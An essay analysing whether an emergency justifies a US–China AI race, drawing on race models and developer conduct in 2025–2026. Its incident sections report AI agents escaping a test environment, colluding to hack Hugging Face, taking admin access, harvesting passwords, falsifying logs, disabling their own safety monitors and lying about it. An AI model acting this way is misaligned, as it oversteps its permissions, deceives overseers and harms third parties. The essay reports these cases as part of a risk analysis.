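Relying on it has drawbacks, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define AGI as AI that can act autonomously for long periods in pursuit of complex goals, so a nation that wanted only tools would not be racing to AGI in their sense. The tools would also have to appear suddenly enough that rivals could not copy them. The usual explanation for such a sudden appearance is an intelligence explosion, but the AI systems driving it might be hard to control even if the tools were not. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to leave people less time to make decisions in a crisis, which would add military pressure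 to remove the human operator.

A tool would leave the other dangers much as they were. A rival threatened by a decisive tool has the same reason to attack the project as one threatened by an agent, and an obedient tool would serve a small group planning a coup at least as well as a disobedient agent would.

### Doubts about loss of control

Some people think loss of control is too unlikely to worry about. Whether this rescues the case for a race depends on why they think so.

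Many doubts are about how powerful AI will become, or how quickly. Rendall and colleagues name David Thorstad and Tom Reed as perhaps the strongest critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion. Without one, developers would have more time to notice that a system was going wrong and correct it, but rivals would also have more time to catch up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss two other doubts that have the same double effect. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner point to diminishing returns from adding computing power and data, which make it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, drawing on the history of general-purpose technologies, think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Fearon's scepticism also has this double effect, because any countermeasures that could frustrate a superintelligent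 attacker would help against a Chinese system as well as a runaway one.

Rendall and colleagues answer Fearon that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. But if Fearon and the other doubters are right, there is less reason both to fear a race and to run one. Someone who takes this view can dismiss the shared-assumption version, but only by giving up the claim that there is an emergency.

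A different kind of sceptic expects AI to become immensely powerful and also expects it to obey. On her view, the winner of the race could still gain a decisive advantage. She accepts the first premise of the shared-assumption version but denies that rapid growth would make control much harder, perhaps because she thinks alignment will be easy. The shared-assumption version does not refute her view, so a critic needs evidence that control would become much harder.

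Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when this helps them get a reward. Among other evidence, they cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI platform. They also mention that 40% of AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. This evidence isn't conclusive, since present systems fall well short of superintelligence and 40% is a minority. But a government would need a good reason to ignore a minority that large.

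Some writers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is right and do it. Philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would reach the same moral views, and Rendall and colleagues add that a system might recognise moral truths without choosing to act on them.

Reliable obedience would also bring dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the less likely a takeover by misaligned AI is, the more likely catastrophic misuse may be. A system that does whatever its operators want will also obey a would-be dictator. And if the sceptic expects obedience because developers will test their systems carefully and correct the faults they find, that is a reason to keep the constraints that make developers do this.

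### What the race is supposed to protect

Whether a policy is self-defeating depends on its aim. If the aim is only that China should never rule the United States, a race that killed everyone would achieve it and so would not be self-defeating. Hardly anyone would state the aim so crudely, but a slogan about beating China doesn't exclude it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials in an AI race might reason like Cold Warriors who said "Better dead than Red", and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

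The emergency argument needs a broader aim, because Walzer's exception exists to protect a political community. If all its members die, the community has not been saved from conquest in any sense they would have cared about. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar view from defensive realism, a theory of international relations in which states put their own survival first. For such a state, being at an adversary's mercy is a worst-case outcome, and so is human extinction, since no state can outlast humanity.

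A supporter of racing could still argue that conquest would be worse than extinction, perhaps because a tyranny with superintelligence might never end. That view is intelligible and would change how the risks compare, but supporters have to defend it openly, since many of the people whose lives were at risk would disagree. It also overlooks cases in which humans survive a loss of control. They might live under AI systems they could not correct or remove, and their community would then have lost its self-government much as it would to a foreign conqueror.

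The argument faces different problems if its aim is stated differently. If the race is meant to preserve liberal democracy, it also fails if the people who control the winning system overthrow democracy at home. If it is meant to preserve American supremacy, racing might serve that aim fairly well, but Walzer's exception does not cover the loss of supremacy.

### What remains when the plea fails

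Suppose a man is driving an injured friend to hospital and claims the right to run red lights. If running them makes his friend more likely to die, because of the risk of a crash, the emergency gives him no such right, and he has to stop like everyone else. He has done nothing wrong by setting out for the hospital, and he may still take the fastest road.

The objection to an AI race has the same limited effect. It shows only that the emergency plea does not justify setting aside the duty not to endanger people, so that duty applies as it did before. If dropping the constraints is wrong, it is wrong because of that duty. The failure of the plea will not matter to someone who recognises no such duty, or who agrees with Trump that the danger is a hoax.

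A nation could also give other reasons for wanting AGI early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that aligned AGI might cure diseases and greatly increase economic growth, and that it would be better to have these benefits sooner, other things being equal. But this is an ordinary argument about benefits, which has to be weighed against the duty of safety without the special permission that an emergency might have given.

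The failure of an emergency argument is not a reason to oppose speed itself. A country that builds power stations faster, recruits more researchers or protects its models from theft may reach AGI sooner without dropping any safety constraint. A faster schedule becomes a problem when it leaves too little time for work that safety requires. If developers need six months to find out whether they can control a new system, a government that gives them three has dropped a constraint, even if it has not repealed any rule.

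## Models of how racing lowers safety

The objection to an all-out race depends on the claim that dropping safety constraints would add at least as much danger as winning would remove. No AI race has run to its end, so researchers use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how competitors would treat safety. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), and several later models extend it.

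### Skimping to win

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

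Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is close to what supporters of the emergency argument think about a Chinese victory.

In an invented example, two equally capable teams each have a safety level of 0.9 and a 50% chance of winning. One of them could cut its safety to 0.7, which would raise its chance of winning to 70%. This assumes that luck plays some part, whereas in the original model the higher score always wins. If enmity is 1, the team cares only about winning safely. Keeping its precautions has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and cutting them has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the team cuts them.

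If the team values a rival's safe win at 0.8, keeping its precautions is worth 0.81, including 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 from the cases in which the rival wins safely. Cutting them is worth only 0.706, so the team keeps them. Cutting them is better only if the team values a rival's safe win at less than about 0.22.

In the hostile case, the other team soon has the same reason to cut safety. It will win safely 27% of the time if it stays at 0.9 and 35% of the time if it drops to 0.7. Once both have cut, each again has a 50% chance of winning, but the risk of disaster has risen from 10% to 30% and each team's expected value has fallen from 0.45 to 0.35.

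The example can also be used to check whether a race could pass the emergency argument's own test. For a hostile team, the threat is the chance of any outcome other than its own safe victory, which is 55% at the start. If the team cuts its safety and the rival does nothing, the threat falls to 51%, even though the risk of disaster rises from 10% to 24%. If the rival also cuts its safety, the threat rises to 65%. On these figures, a nation could reduce the total threat by cutting safety, but not if its rival did the same.

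### What makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They suggest that teams might reach one gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. This is less odd than it sounds, because an organisation may know what resources it has without knowing how hard it is to build AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, so a high *μ* means that skill matters a great deal compared with skimping. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes its AI riskier in the cases where it would have won anyway, at a cost of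 *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at total safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and enmity both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The risk of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, again up to a maximum of 1. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could draw level only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, so winning would be worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6), so the runner-up has no reason to compete. If enmity were 1, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.3 with the same lead.

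There is also a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Setting *μ* to 2 in the formulas gives these risks of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams never makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how strong they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and so does a team that knows a rival is just behind it.

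There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to beat a larger field. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams can also be safer if they know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

The effect of enmity is a problem for the emergency argument. The argument assigns enmity a value close to 1, and the model predicts the most danger when both sides do this.

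### Luck, leaders and laggards

In the original model, a tiny advantage guarantees victory, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add a quantity that they call decisiveness, *m*. If a state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety, then its chance of beating state *j* is

P(*i* wins) = exp(*mkᵢ*) / [exp(*mkᵢ*) + exp(*mkⱼ*)]

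An advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness, *m*, is 1 and an 88% chance when it is 10. The 70% chance in the two-team example corresponds to a decisiveness of about 4.2. If decisiveness were only 1, cutting safety to 0.7 would lower the hostile team's expected value from 0.45 to about 0.38, so even that team would keep its precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are more dangerous in most conditions. They also qualify the finding about information. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. States that can see each other's capabilities may learn that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and skimp on safety. The danger from learning that the race is close outweighs the benefit of learning that it isn't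 only when a small advantage is likely to settle the result.

They therefore warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can persuade states that the race is more decisive than it is. Early in a technology's development, luck matters a great deal and cutting corners gains little, so the hype can lead states to take risks for very little advantage. The emergency argument, which treats a small lead as possibly final, could have this effect whether or not it is correct.

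Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two extensions in which safety falls further. If the losing state's tests can also cause a disaster, each state benefits less from its own caution and so chooses less of it. If autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, which the researchers think is likely, a democracy also lowers its safety when it races against an autocracy.

A supporter of racing might draw a more hopeful lesson from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader whose lead is at least as large as the level of enmity does not need to give up any safety. A real state might not use its lead this way.

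A large lead also affects the state that is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states choose in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better, and the state that is behind may catch up. In the model, the race is often safest when the laggard has little hope of winning, because it then has little reason to gamble. If hostility is moderate, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. But if hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it may deploy technology that it barely understands. The leader may then take more risks as well, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

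Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race. Those at the front don't need to cheat and those at the back have given up, but a runner slightly too far behind to win fairly might win by cutting a corner. On this view, a lead can make the leader more careful but the race more dangerous. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the prize is large, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap between the two.

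### Spending safety on speed

Better safety research does not necessarily make a race safer. Suppose researchers discover a cheaper way to make AI systems safe and share it with every developer. Developers could then build the same systems at a lower risk, or more powerful systems at the old risk. Economists call the second response risk compensation, and it may also reduce the benefit of seat belts.

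In one of Stafford and colleagues' simulations, with enmity at 0.3, whether the two states hold back depends on the chance that a state causes a disaster each time it deploys the most powerful version it can build. If this chance is above about 20%, both states can hold back. Between about 17% and 20%, only the laggard can. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage. A safety improvement that lowers this chance from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely over the whole race.

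Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Trager, Emery-Xu, Stafford and two co-authors. In that model, competition can cancel out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but an overall increase in risk requires restrictive assumptions and is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Competition is also less likely to cancel out large safety improvements than small ones, because further gains in performance eventually become too expensive for developers.

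Safety research may help most when developers are least careful. If developers are already building the most powerful systems they can, they have no further risks to take, so any improvement makes those systems safer. Cautious developers, however, may respond to a small improvement by becoming less cautious. Risk compensation is therefore a poor reason to abandon safety research during an all-out race. But a government that wants to race moderately, and expects research to keep the risk down, has to explain why its developers and its rival's won't use the improvement to go faster.

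### When danger restrains the racers

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) gives self-interest a more useful role. It models two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

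When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader eventually stops and waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster progress in safety favours restraint, but the firms may still race even when safety knowledge can advance almost as fast as they can.

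This result suggests that competition need not steadily lower safety. If both sides think the danger is serious, they might slow down out of fear for themselves. Secrecy makes this harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that two firms that would each stop if and only if the other stopped end up in a war of attrition when they cannot monitor each other well. Each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

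Transparency helps here because firms can observe each other over time and make their own restraint depend on what the other does. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, information usually increases the danger, because each team makes a single choice and can use what it learns about a rival only to decide how hard to compete.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of competition using a model in which three companies race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power the companies devote to research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

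These figures are much less informative than they look. The 75% and the 18 months both come from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project. Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose the pace the scenario assumed. The model is therefore not evidence that real companies would race this fast.

Gan's model is more useful for separating the causes of the race. A company gains from speed partly because it may win the prize and partly because others bear some of the added danger. If the risk at full speed is 75%, removing the contest for the prize first eliminates over 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the share is 69%. Averaging over both orders of removal lowers these shares to 65% and 44%, but the prize is still a large part of the problem.

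In Gan's model, delay helps only when safety researchers learn enough in the extra months to offset the longer exposure to dangerous systems. If every system were equally dangerous in use and training new ones added no danger, slowing down would increase the risk. Someone who thinks safety research makes little progress without more powerful systems to study could use this point to defend speed.

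### From equations to governments

People do not always behave like the players in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and their unsafe choices raised the chance of one, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

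The experimenters had predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who were ahead tended to be safer, although this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment gives some support to the idea that competitors copy each other's risks. But a setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone, and volunteers playing for small stakes are not much like a government and its advisers.

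The models also assume some of what a critic of racing needs to prove. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Armstrong and colleagues, among others, to support their assumption that racing means giving up some safety for a competitive advantage. Armstrong and colleagues' model explains why competitors would do this if safety slows them down, but it cannot establish that safety does slow them down, because the score already assumes it. If some precautions also made a system work better, a team could race without dropping them.

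Other simplifications also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's resources in advance and leave out spying and negotiated agreements. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its model gives every player the same rate of learning about safety. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, so no team in their model prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. An official who did have that preference, as in the slogan "Better dead than Red", would be more dangerous than any of the teams they model.

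The models' parameters are also hard to estimate. Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1, or the decisiveness of a race to superintelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues match their results to historical cases such as the missile race of the 1950s, but they chose those cases to illustrate their model, so the matches do not test it. The models are more useful for identifying what would make a race more dangerous than for estimating how dangerous one would be.

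Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that competitors know how much danger they are accepting. The team described earlier, which values a rival's safe win at 0.8, sensibly keeps its safety at 0.9. But if it wrongly believed that the precautions it could drop were useless, it would expect its safety to stay at 0.9 without them. It would then calculate that dropping them would raise its expected value from 0.81 to about 0.85, when doing so would actually lower it to 0.706. A government that considers the danger imaginary would make the same mistake, even if it didn't hate its rival.

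## What AI developers did under competition in 2025 and 2026

The behavior of real developers shows better than any theoretical model whether competitors trade safety for speed. In 2025 and 2026, several companies were competing to build the most capable AI, and some published detailed accounts of their policies and accidents.

Those accounts are easy to overinterpret. A safeguard can fail in a company that has no rivals, and a company that weakens a promise under pressure may never do any harm. The questions for each case are whether a developer dropped a safeguard or had one fail, whether competition was the cause, and whether the result resembled a loss of control.

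### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted the first version of its safety policy, promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. This resembles the emergency argument on a smaller scale, with a careless competitor in place of a hostile state. Anthropic's version at least addresses the total danger, by claiming that a lone pause could leave the world less safe.

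Anthropic said that competition was one cause of the change. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Firstpost quotes a company statement blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These statements aren't conclusive, because a company might prefer to blame its rivals for a decision that suited it anyway. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it changed the policy because it expected a reckless race.

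Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no single company could implement some of the safeguards Anthropic might eventually need. It cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible". Restraint by competitors would not have made that standard achievable, but a company without competitors could have waited until it was.

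Anthropic replaced the old promise with narrower ones for "highly capable" models, such as a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make a strong case for safety and it can't match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, where safety is most likely to suffer. In one version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader likewise takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

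The older policy also had an escape clause, which became broader over time. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, in a situation where AI would help with the defence. That comes close to Walzer's tests of imminence and gravity, with a success condition added. The second version required only that another developer be about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since 2026 the company has started from a lower level of protection and promised stronger measures only if others adopt them or if it has a clear lead. In less than three years, an exception for emergencies had become the normal policy for future safeguards. Lund's defence of Walzer depends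 on keeping the exception narrow, and Anthropic failed to do that even with a rule it had written for itself.

The effect on safety is less clear. Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that the company would pause. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive to deny that its models had crossed a threshold. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, a statement of intent rather than a promise. The rewrite is good evidence that competition weakens commitments about the future, but it does little to show that competition has increased the danger so far.

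Anthropic also introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse while it was competing, in May 2025. It did not wait for others to do so, and it called the cost reasonable. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar safety policies since 2023. Competition for a good reputation can evidently raise standards when the safeguards are affordable.

### The attack on Hugging Face

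In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and many of these agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

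OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that, during these tests, the company did not run the software it already had for checking many of its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This gap is harder to excuse. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

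Staff also missed or misjudged several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June an alert led security staff to one of the tests, but OpenAI says the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, and four days later the agents broke into Hugging Face.

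It is much harder to show that OpenAI made these mistakes because it was racing. OpenAI gives a technical explanation and does not mention competitive pressure. The company says that training had sometimes rewarded agents for reaching a goal by unintended means, and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

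A company in a race has a motive to leave that out. People in a hurry might well restart a test after two days, but so might people who believed they had fixed the fault. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or see why it mattered. After the attack, it began to require monitoring for all training and testing in which models this capable use tools. It could presumably have extended its monitors earlier, but it does not say in its account whether it had been saving time and computing power or had not seen the need. Internal messages about schedules and budgets would be better evidence. Some may emerge, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

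METR's investigation could not settle the question. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved and reasoned. Their remit did not include the earlier incidents in training or the company's own investigation.

The harm resembled loss of control in some ways, because agents broke the limits on their behaviour for weeks without anyone stopping them. OpenAI could still shut them down, and it began to do so on 19 July when it noticed suspicious activity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, described "significant loss of control events", and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

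Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the problem in front of them. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a system can seek resources or resist interference without malice. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Others looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All this effort was pointless, since the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's scoring system did not include. Still, some agents refused to take part, the others often obstructed one another, and none was anywhere near superintelligent.

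The incident gives more direct evidence on whether removing safeguards adds danger. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during this kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software it normally has in ChatGPT. OpenAI was measuring its own product on one kind of task, but the result suggests that removing safeguards can make a large difference, whatever the motive. A government in a race might keep these particular safeguards, since giving a model instructions takes almost no effort. It would have more reason to cut slower work, such as finding out in May why agents were leaving messages for one another.

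### Incidents elsewhere and afterwards

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reports. Competition could explain why this happened at all three companies, but they were also building similar systems and testing them before release, which could explain it equally well. Separating the two explanations would require a developer with equally advanced models and no rivals, and there isn't one.

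The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two more cases, both in internal coding jobs. On 3 October an agent told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off safety alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor and then told a programmer that it hadn't. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI has also disclosed that an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

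These cases apparently did little damage, but in one respect they are more worrying than a break-in, because people can't correct behaviour they can't see. OpenAI did not know whether the agents in the October cases had followed instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring. Until someone knows the cause, there is no basis for saying that competition contributed.

### Developers that slowed down

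The leading companies also gave up time for safety. Early in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. By August OpenAI had slowed down without such help. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also delayed the release of its upcoming Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices, according to Axios. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was shifting resources towards safety. OpenAI said the work came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

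OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them out. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Anthropic said in August that it had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

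These decisions count against the idea that competitors always sacrifice safety. They better fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms hold back once the danger to themselves is high enough. OpenAI had good reason to believe it was in danger, since agents had taken over part of its infrastructure and state officials were investigating.

However, OpenAI's first pause followed a break-in at another company, and its second followed another escape. Developers who slow down only after an accident are relying on being able to recover from the first bad one. Recovery was possible in July 2026, but it might not be after an accident with a much more powerful system.

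The pauses also had limited effect. Both October monitoring failures happened within a week of the restart. They occurred in coding work, not training, so the restart probably did not cause them, but they suggest that 11 days had not been enough to solve the underlying problem. METR and Redwood Research also reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

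It is also unclear how OpenAI would behave if pausing meant losing the lead to a less careful rival. Supporters of the emergency argument have this situation in mind, and Anthropic has declined to make a promise about it.

### From companies to governments

All of this evidence comes from companies racing one another. A company that loses to a competitor loses money and influence, but its staff don't come under foreign rule. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity between American companies would presumably be well below the enmity toward China that the emergency argument implies. If competition can weaken safety promises at these lower stakes, it would probably weaken them more when a government believes its country's survival is in question.

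A state programme might be safer in other respects. A government could merge rival projects, and in most versions of the model a race with fewer teams is less dangerous. It could also provide better security. According to the RAND report that Anthropic cites, the highest security standard will probably require help from national security agencies. The evidence from companies may therefore overstate the pressure inside a national programme and understate the pressure between nations.

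Secrecy would remove some of the checks that worked in 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected the activity that led it to discover the cause. OpenAI then published a long technical report, gave outside researchers more than a thousand transcripts, and has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Companies also answer to courts and customers, and laws such as California's require them to publish safety frameworks. A classified programme would have strong reasons to disclose much less. If its agents broke into other organisations' systems, the victims might never learn who was responsible, or a foreign government might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack.

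Outside scrutiny was limited even with OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, and the researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment and stood by its conclusions, but it acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers had affected some drafting choices. It has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A government could give inspectors security clearances and the power to halt a training run. But it would also have to give them enough time to investigate, which would be hard for leaders who had dropped safety constraints to save time.

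## Weighing rival domination against loss of control

Racing could make loss of control more likely and still reduce the total danger, if rival domination were bad enough and a race made it much less likely. Two people who agree about every probability may therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how bad a rival's rule would be.

### The break-even rule

Let the harm from loss of control be 1 and the harm from rival domination be *D*. If *D* is 0.5, domination is half as bad as loss of control, so a 20% chance of domination is as bad as a 10% chance of loss of control. Suppose at most one of these disasters can happen. A policy with a probability *L* of loss of control and a probability *R* of rival domination then has an expected harm of *L* + *DR*.

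Racing has a lower expected harm than careful development only if

*L*(race) + *D* × *R*(race) < *L*(care) + *D* × *R*(care)

Rearranging this gives the break-even rule:

*L*(race) − *L*(care) < *D* × [*R*(care) − *R*(race)]

In words, the rise in the risk of losing control has to be smaller than *D* times the fall in the risk of domination.

Suppose that racing carries a 15% risk of loss of control and a 5% risk of rival domination, while care carries risks of 8% and 20%. Racing raises the first risk by 7 percentage points and lowers the second by 15, so it has the lower expected harm only if *D* is greater than 7/15, or about 0.47. If *D* is 0.3, the expected harm is 0.165 with racing and 0.14 with care, so care is better. If *D* is 0.6, the figures are 0.18 and 0.20, so racing is better.

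Someone who thinks conquest is worse than extinction will set *D* above 1, and on these figures she will favour a race. But if a race increased the risk of losing control without lowering the risk of domination, it would be unjustified whatever the value of *D*.

### How bad each disaster would be

Loss of control might kill everyone. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a simple scenario in which an escaped AI system hacks humanoid robots, uses them to spread biological weapons, and then takes its time rebuilding the infrastructure it needs. They also think a gradual handover of power to AI systems could become irreversible once switching the systems off would wreck the economy. People would survive this, at least for a while, but would no longer run their own affairs.

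*D* is the badness of rival domination divided by the badness of loss of control, so it rises if some losses of control are milder than extinction. Suppose that rival domination is 0.3 times as bad as extinction. *D* would be 0.3 if loss of control always meant extinction. If loss of control were on average only 0.6 times as bad as extinction, *D* would be 0.5, which is enough for racing to pass in the example.

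Rival domination covers an even wider range of outcomes. At the mild end, a state with the best AI dictates terms of trade and settles territorial disputes in its own favour, which is closer to what Walzer called ordinary defeat. At the other end, a totalitarian government rules and nobody can remove it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might produce an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but consider Aschenbrenner's fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable, given how much superintelligence would add to a government's power to coerce and manipulate.

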